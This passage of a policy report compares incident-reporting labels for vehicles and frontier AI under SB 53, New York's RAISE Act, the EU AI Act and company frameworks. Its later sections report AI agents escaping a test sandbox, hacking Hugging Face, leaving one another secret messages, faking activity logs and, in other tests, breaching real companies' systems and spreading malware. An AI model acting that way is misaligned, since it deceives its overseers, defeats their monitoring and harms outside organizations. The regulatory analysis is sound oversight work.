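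The explanation resembles the one Becton Dickinson gave for its late device reports, and it could well be true. NHTSA's October letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), describes "older data" that Tesla's systems had failed to search properly and that the company later checked for reportable crashes. The 120 late reports are also only about 3 percent of the nearly 4,000 Tesla had filed by September 2026. But the count of late reports leaves out any crashes that Tesla never reported.

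NHTSA had reason to suspect that Tesla had left some crashes unreported. In a letter, it asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people and that, according to a news story, the company blamed on a drunk driver. The reporting requirement depends on whether the driving system was on, not on what caused the crash, so a drunk driver would not excuse Tesla from reporting, though Tesla may have had data showing that the system was off. In a September version of the letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla to list every reportable crash it knew about from customers' claims but had not reported. In the October version, NHTSA replaced that request with a question about how Tesla handled complaints and lawsuits that its own data did not support.

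The order's wording may be part of the problem. It explicitly makes an unverified allegation enough to establish that a crash happened, or that it caused a death, an injury or an airbag deployment. It doesn't mention allegations that the system was on, so a company could argue that its own data is enough to settle whether it was, even when a surviving driver says it was on.

NHTSA found more signs of missing reports while investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system despite its name, copes with glare and fog. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA concluded that this could have led to underreporting (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). One fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, but Tesla did not report it until June 27, 2024. The next day, Tesla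 began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. NHTSA did not say that the report led to the update, but the seven-month delay matters more if filing a report prompts engineers to look at a fault.

If Tesla's explanation is right, these delays came from poor detection. Neither redaction nor a proven false statement accounts for them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that differences in companies' access to data can make one system look safer than another, just as a factory without vapor sensors looks cleaner than one with them. Tesla's 85 percent share of reports may therefore partly reflect how much data it gets from its cars.

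### Five seconds or thirty

The senators' letter mostly concerns the safety statistics that Tesla publishes about itself, which the order doesn't govern. The senators draw on a Reuters investigation to object to Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving is up to ten times safer than a human driver.

One objection concerns how recently the system must have been on for a crash to count. If a driver takes over 12 seconds before hitting a barrier, Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA, but its own statistics exclude it because they count only crashes in which the system was on in the five seconds before impact. A short window leaves out crashes in which the software created a danger that the driver failed to escape, while a long one includes crashes that the driver caused alone. NHTSA has good reason to prefer the longer window when looking for defects, but neither window gives an exact count of crashes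 that the software caused.

The senators' complaint about crash types is harder to answer. They say Tesla compared its own airbag-deployment crashes with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category. If two groups of cars each had 100 airbag crashes and 200 tow-away crashes over the same distance, comparing the first group's airbag crashes with the second group's tow-aways would make the first group look twice as safe, even though their records are identical. Federal figures for airbag crashes were available. Tesla also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.

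Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that it may not record some crashes because of poor reception or damage to a car's communication equipment. The senators argue that the missing crashes could include some of the worst.

These problems come from definitions. Nobody outside Tesla can correct them using the federal reports, because NHTSA doesn't collect mileage. The senators asked the agency to require it, along with reports of dangerous events that don't end in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

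### Which takeovers count?

California had earlier tried to capture such events by requiring companies testing self-driving cars to file yearly reports of "disengagements", when the car stopped driving itself or the test driver took over. The state's definition, quoted in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), covered a failure of the technology or a situation in which "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take control immediately.

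Companies had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles, and test drivers at each company take over 100 times. The first reports every takeover. The second reviews its recordings, concludes that the car would have managed on its own in 90 cases, and reports the other ten. The second appears to go 10,000 miles between disengagements and the first only 1,000, although their cars performed equally well. The second company may sincerely believe its analysis, so the reports alone can't show whether it relabeled any takeovers. A company that cares about its ranking also has a reason to discourage test drivers from taking over as a precaution, which could make testing more dangerous.

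California's forms made the reports harder to compare. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) set no standard categories for causes, and before 2018 some companies didn't clearly separate takeovers by the driver from shutdowns by the software, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021). The reports also omitted the type of road, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes, so a company testing on empty highways could look better than one testing in central San Francisco. Lin and colleagues add that the DMV never intended the reports to rank companies.

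In April 2026, California adopted rules that replaced disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights". It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which is much broader than the definition companies had been given. Since the regulator itself interpreted the category in two ways, companies could have done so too.

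Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. The industry had asked for this change to avoid reporting routine takeovers. It should remove many trivial reports, but the company still judges the cause. If a test driver takes over because software working as designed doesn't yield to a cyclist, the company could say that nothing malfunctioned.

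The new rules also require data on hard braking, immobilized vehicles and miles traveled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies have less room to interpret this data. If the test driver brakes hard for the cyclist, the event may appear in the data regardless of what the company thinks of its software.

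## What must frontier AI developers report, and under which labels?

California's new rules for self-driving cars require a company to judge whether its software malfunctioned. The state's law on the most capable AI models requires harder judgments, such as whether someone lost control of a model or the model deceived its developer. New York and the European Union have comparable laws, and AI companies have also created their own labels for models with dangerous abilities.

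### California's "critical safety incident"

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

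Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

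A frontier developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behavior.)
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

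Some hypothetical cases show how much depends on these conditions:

| What happens | Critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No |
| Thieves use the stolen weights to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies | Yes, if the death resulted from the theft |
| An AI agent ignores an order to stop and deletes $20 million worth of records | Probably not |
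| An AI agent ignores an order to stop and injures a warehouse worker | Yes, if this was a "loss of control" |
| A model switches off its monitoring and lies about it, in a test designed to tempt it to do so | No |
| The same model does this during ordinary work for its developer | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". The agent in the warehouse disobeyed an order, but its developer might call this a malfunction, particularly if a second order stopped it.

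The deleted records are only "probably not" an incident because the second category is ambiguous. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, but the law doesn't specify whether the resulting harm must be that large. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent that injures 12 people, a developer could argue that no catastrophe materialized, while a regulator could argue that the danger was catastrophic and 12 injuries are enough harm to qualify.

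The fourth category is the only one that doesn't require harm, but it has the most conditions. It applies only if the model deceives its developer, not just a customer. The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit this behavior, so it doesn't apply if a model deceives its monitors during an ordinary test of programming skill. The developer must still decide whether the episode shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the law gives no baseline for measuring the increase.

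SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" a second time in its whistleblower protections. Under that definition, a theft of model weights counts if it results in property damage, even if nobody is hurt. The definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't expand what the company must report. The law may therefore protect an employee responsible for preventing a theft that damages only property, even though the company wouldn't have to report that theft as a critical safety incident.

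Earlier drafts of SB 53 required broader reporting. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, lawmakers responded to the bill's opponents by limiting some categories to incidents that result in harm. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

### Deadlines, readers and penalties in California

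A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so the starting point is somewhat unclear. Suppose engineers learn on March 1 that a model has hidden its actions from them, and the company concludes on March 20 that this materially increased catastrophic risk. If discovery means learning of the behavior, the report is due on March 16. If it means recognizing the behavior as a critical safety incident, the report is due on April 4. The SEC's four-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks gives companies similar leeway over timing, although that rule prohibits unreasonable delay.

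The report must give the date of the incident, describe it briefly, and state why it qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports through the same portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

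The public can't obtain any of these reports through a records request. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The label therefore differs from "recall" or "death" in the federal databases, where anyone can look up the company's name.

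Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, whether or not an incident has occurred. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

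A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum was $10 million before the late amendments. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they don't.

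An event can cause legal trouble for a developer even if it isn't a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack that year involving OpenAI. In November, the California Attorney General's office (2026), in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A company can be accused of misleading the public even if the underlying event wasn't a critical safety incident. SB 53 leaves a company's duties under other laws in place. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good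 faith.

### New York's version

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, used a different label, "safety incident", for what developers would have to report. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the label covered any known case of critical harm. It also covered several kinds of events that did no harm but gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of it, including the theft or escape of a model's weights, the failure of important controls, and a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested.

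Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She signed the resulting amendment in March 2026. The amended act uses the label "critical safety incident", and its four categories match California's. Stolen weights are now reportable only if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury as a result. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

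New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours and defined its start more carefully. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has. In the earlier example, if what the engineers learned on March 1 supported a reasonable belief, the report would be due on March 4, even if the company didn't reach a conclusion until March 20. However, the text joins the two starting points with "or" without specifying that the earlier one applies, so a company might argue that it can wait for its own determination. As in California, an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

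Reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office may share them with other government bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending them securely to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The office's first annual report with anonymized information is due in January 2028, a year after California's.

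Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. New York also requires large developers to register, and will publish a list of those that have. Unlike in California, developers need the office's agreement to use an alternative schedule for the summaries of internal risk. The office can also write rules that require more reporting, including on what happened after an incident.

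Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on November 10. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

### Could federal law replace the state labels?

Both state laws let a state office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead. New York's law would still require that the state receive a copy of each report, but California's would not.

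Congress could also override the state laws without enacting an equivalent. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026, House members from both parties proposed a framework that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Despite these proposals, New York was still preparing to enforce its act in November.

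States have continued to add rules. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law modeled on those of California and New York, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). It starts in 2027 and requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting a tougher law (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

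### Europe's "serious incident" and "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act has one label for events and another for models. The label for events is "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

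A company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Where appropriate, it must also tell national authorities. The Act sets no number of days for these companies, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help companies show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to the following deadlines, which run from when they learn of their model's involvement:

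| What the model's involvement leads to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The period starts once a company reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm, even without proof. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

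Some of the hypothetical cases would get different labels in Europe and America. The theft of weights that hurts nobody is outside California's definition but inside the code's five-day category. An AI agent that deletes $20 million worth of records may have done "serious harm to property" in Europe, but the loss is well below California's $1 billion threshold. But a model that deceives its developer without causing any of the listed harms isn't a serious incident under the AI Act, while in California it may be a critical safety incident.

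The EU AI Act applies the label "systemic risk" to a model before anything has gone wrong. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be presumed to have systemic risk in Europe but wouldn't be a frontier model in California.

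The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because providers plan their computing power in advance, the duty can begin before training ends. The provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risks. The Commission decides whether to accept this, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so this label is public even though incident reports generally aren't.

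These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk", such as some medical and hiring software, have a separate duty to report serious incidents, on a different timetable.

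### Labels that companies define for themselves

Several developers also label models by how dangerous their abilities are. Each label marks a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra duties. The developer defines the threshold, designs or chooses the tests, and decides whether a model has reached it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such labels, "High" and "Critical", which apply separately to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in the weapons category if it could give people with only a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It is High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a very capable mid-career engineer working for each of them would have in 2024. A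 High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. The September 2025 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might undermine human control. The company also sets "alert thresholds" for its tests, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level, so a model can set off an alert without receiving the label.

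The similar names can mislead. Google DeepMind's "critical" level for help with weapons covers roughly the abilities that OpenAI calls "High", while OpenAI reserves "Critical" for more dangerous ones. Neither company's "critical" level is directly connected to a "critical safety incident", which is an event rather than an ability.

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. In the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the levels named sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon of mass destruction. Anthropic could apply the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold,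 so "ASL-3" didn't always mean the model had crossed it. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the new version relies more on published risk reports in which the company assesses a model's abilities and safeguards together.

### When a company's label becomes a legal one

SB 53 made previously voluntary policies a legal requirement. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what protections it applies as a result. It must comply with its own framework or face the same penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York will impose these duties from January 2027 and require the framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail".

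Neither state sets the thresholds, and a developer can raise one as long as it publishes the modified framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The duty to comply applies to the framework a company publishes under the law, which may differ from its better-known policy. For example, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so SB 53 doesn't necessarily make every promise in that policy enforceable.

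Whether the public sees a label depends on what the developer does with the model. Suppose a large developer's tests show that a new model has crossed its threshold for weapons. If the developer releases the model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the day of release. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

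SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish the result of its assessment if it only uses the model internally. The assessment goes into the confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services. Neither internal use nor giving the model to an outside group mainly for evaluation counts as release.

In Europe, companies that sign the code's safety chapter must also define levels of risk in a framework and decide in advance which risks they will accept. They send the framework to the AI Office, along with a report on each model they put on the market. They need to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

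The labels in force or about to take effect differ in who applies them and who sees them:

| Label | Who applies it | Who sees it | Where judgment enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Critical safety incident" (California) | The frontier developer | The Office of Emergency Services and officials it informs; the yearly report is anonymized | Whether anyone lost control of the model, what caused an injury, and whether deception materially increased catastrophic risk |
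| "Critical safety incident" (New York, from January 2027) | The frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services and officials it informs; the yearly report is anonymized | The same questions, and when the facts support a "reasonable belief" |
| "Serious incident" (EU) | The model's provider | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Whether the model indirectly led to the harm, and whether the harm was serious |
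| "Systemic risk" (EU) | The provider notifies and the Commission decides | The public, through the Commission's list | Whether a model above the computing threshold is an exception, or one below it belongs in the category |
| "High" and "Critical" (OpenAI) | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group | The public, in summary, if OpenAI releases the model | Whether test results show meaningful help to people with little training |
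| Critical capability level (Google DeepMind) | Google DeepMind | The public, in summary, if the company releases the model | Whether a model that sets off an alert has reached the level itself |
| AI Safety Level (Anthropic) | Anthropic | The public, in summary, if Anthropic releases the model | Whether the company can rule out a dangerous ability, and which safeguards are enough |

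## What does this evidence predict for frontier AI disclosure?

Nearly every label for frontier AI depends on the developer's own judgment. The way organizations in other industries have used similar discretion suggests five predictions, some much better supported than others.

| Prediction | Support from older cases | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers classify borderline events as just short of a reportable incident | Moderate: device makers filed patients' deaths under milder categories, and companies corrected their accounts quietly, though honest disagreement may explain many cases | Outsiders reread the original logs and find that developers overstated severity as often as they understated it |
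| Developers describe models as outside a category that calls for a safety report | Fairly weak: recalls and driver assistance show the opportunity more clearly than the motive | Outsiders test the excluded models and find them clearly less dangerous than the included ones |
| Developers skip or weaken tests when a model is near a capability threshold | Strong in theory but thin in practice, because a test that nobody ran leaves no record | Independent testers who try much harder get the same results |
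| Developers time reports to coincide with launches or rivals' bad news | Weak: companies announced only about 4 percent more breaches on predictably busy days | Developers take as long to report in quiet weeks as in busy ones |
| Developers teach employees to avoid words that could trigger a report | One company, General Motors, in great detail | Internal documents show engineers using the legal terms freely and managers acting on them |

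California's law has been in force for less than a year, so there is little record to test these predictions against. Most of that record comes from a few months in 2026, when developers learned that their models had broken into other organizations' computers.

### A hack below the threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so it could measure how well its models could hack. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service for fetching software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, which they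 had inferred might hold the answers to the test.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated at OpenAI's request. It found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, as the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". There was no sign that anyone had been hurt, so the only reporting category that could have applied was the one for deceptive models, which excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception.

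KQED takes this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, but one could argue otherwise. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not faked logs. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running record of such incidents, infers from OpenAI's timeline that the company was still training the model at the time, not evaluating a finished one. If so, the exclusion might not apply at all. The state official gave his view about two weeks before METR published its findings.

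OpenAI could still answer that the deception did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a process for detecting and triaging critical safety incidents, so the company makes this judgment before any regulator does.

The case is weak evidence of relabeling, because OpenAI published the main facts and the state agreed that the company owed no report. It is better evidence that a serious event can fall below the reporting threshold even when everyone applies the rule faithfully. Europe may have a similar gap. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the hack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

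To test the prediction properly, outsiders would need the logs of many borderline events. Suppose they disagreed with a developer's classification in ten cases. Honest confusion should produce errors in both directions, as NHTSA found when companies mixed up driver assistance and automated driving. If each direction is equally likely, the chance that at least nine of the ten errors favor the developer is

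(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 1.1 percent

Mild events probably outnumber severe ones, so honest errors should overstate severity more often than they understate it. That would make nine errors in the developer's favor even harder to attribute to chance.

### One mistake, four companies

A second group of incidents allows a rough comparison between developers. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, ran exercises for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google in the spring of 2026. The models were supposed to work in a closed simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them live internet access, and models from all four companies got into real systems. Irregular said the breaches were all part of one issue and that it told the developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

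Each company then decided for itself what to say in public.

| Company | When the public learned (2026) | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to search its own records |
| OpenAI | Early August | The Hugging Face investigation and Anthropic's disclosure |
| Meta | Early August | A report by a news outlet, The Information |
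| Google | September 18 | Questions from *The Wall Street Journal* |

These dates don't give much support to the prediction about timing. According to UC Today's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*, Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on July 23, confirmed the incidents by July 24, began telling the affected organizations on July 27 and went public three days later, so it could hardly have waited long for a convenient moment. Meta confirmed its incident within about a day of unveiling a new coding agent (Fortune, 2026). But journalists had forced the timing, and a company would not choose to launch a product next to that story.

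The announcements clustered, as car recalls do. In this case there is direct evidence for innocent explanations, since the companies shared a supplier and one company's announcement prompted another to check its records. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have found it easier to disclose after a rival had, but the timing can be explained without that.

Google fits the prediction about borderline events better. It did not disclose its three incidents until the *Journal* approached it, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which draws on earlier press reports, Google considered the episode a case of "mistaken identity", not an "example of model misalignment".

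"Mistaken identity" fairly describes part of what happened, because the fictional target in the exercise had the same name as a real company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case, used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google contacted the affected companies. Anthropic's worst incident was more serious. Willison describes how Claude uploaded malware to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it from there.

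So the company with perhaps the mildest incidents stayed silent longest. The worked model predicts this, but an honest belief that the incidents were too small to announce would also explain it. Google's reasoning is questionable because the company judged the incidents by whether its model was misaligned. Neither California's definition nor the European code uses that test, and the other three companies disclosed incidents with the same cause. If Google had asked whether its model had entered someone else's computers without permission, all three incidents would have counted.

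### "Not a frontier model"

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. OpenAI said the model outperformed some of its existing ones, particularly at programming. But a spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and would therefore not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Researchers accused the company of lowering its standards. According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, the company later added that the model introduced no new modalities, such as a new kind of input, or ways of interacting with it. Google had faced a similar complaint a few weeks earlier, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and called the release "experimental".

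At the time, no American law required these documents or defined "frontier", so each company could decide which of its models counted. OpenAI's explanation is still plausible. The same week, it published a system card for two other new models, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that its advisory group had found neither to be "High" in any category of danger. A company trying to hide its most dangerous work would be unlikely to document o3, its most advanced reasoning model, and leave out GPT-4.1. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI was saving effort on a lesser model, although without a card outsiders had to take its word that GPT-4.1 was lesser.

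SB 53 now defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which makes this argument harder to make. The next dispute was about a condition in a company's own framework.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was its first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, complained that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so releasing the model without those safeguards would have broken the law.

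OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company argued that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods (long-range autonomy). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report.

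The timing of that clarification weakens OpenAI's answer. It came with the first model that needed it, so nobody can tell how the company would have read the sentence a month earlier. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. However, people often write unclear sentences by accident, and the complaint remains an allegation. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

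The dispute also departs from the prediction. OpenAI announced the label "High" instead of avoiding it, but disputed the duties that came with the label.

### How hard a developer looks

OpenAI's defense depended on a test result, and such results depend on effort. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 5 percent of its attempts, and the threshold is whether it can complete the task at all. The chance that testers see at least one success in n attempts is

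1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 40 percent in ten attempts and 99.4 percent in 100. A developer that stops at ten can therefore truthfully report in most cases that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. Better tools, longer time limits or further training can also raise the success rate, so a developer has many ways to test weakly, few of which would look improper.

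A developer whose model is near a threshold has a reason to stop testing early, because a stronger test can bring extra duties but can't reduce the model's abilities. Arlen described the same problem in companies that prefer not to monitor.

OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project countered that one of OpenAI's earlier, less advanced models had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI may have done the best anyone could, but under its reading of the framework, the lack of a good test helped exempt it from the safeguards.

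A second complaint concerned an assessment that seemed to be missing altogether. In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for the releases that followed, including GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work and the new document showed how its practices matched legal requirements. But the older framework does not assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have made that assessment without publishing it, which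 would be a failure to disclose rather than to test.

METR's investigation had limits too. Mission Local reports that it covered 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. The agreement prevented them from examining what OpenAI knew and when, which could matter a great deal for deadlines that start when a company discovers an incident. But no law required OpenAI to allow an investigation, and most companies that suffer a breach publish far less.

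Some of the record contradicts the prediction. OpenAI made its test stronger by switching off its models' safety filters to measure their hacking ability more accurately. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which its models had reached real organizations. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six.

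A developer could easily make such a spot check in good faith, find nothing and believe it had nothing to report. Anthropic did not notice the incidents until July, though they dated from April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the review began only after OpenAI's disclosure. Until then, Anthropic, much like a factory without a vapor sensor, could not report what it had not detected.

### Careful words and three dismissals

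No AI company is known to have a writing guide like General Motors'. If one exists, it would probably discourage words used in the legal definitions, such as "loss of control" and "deceptive". An engineer could describe the same event by writing "the agent exceeded its task scope", without giving the company's lawyers a reason to think the 15-day reporting deadline applies.

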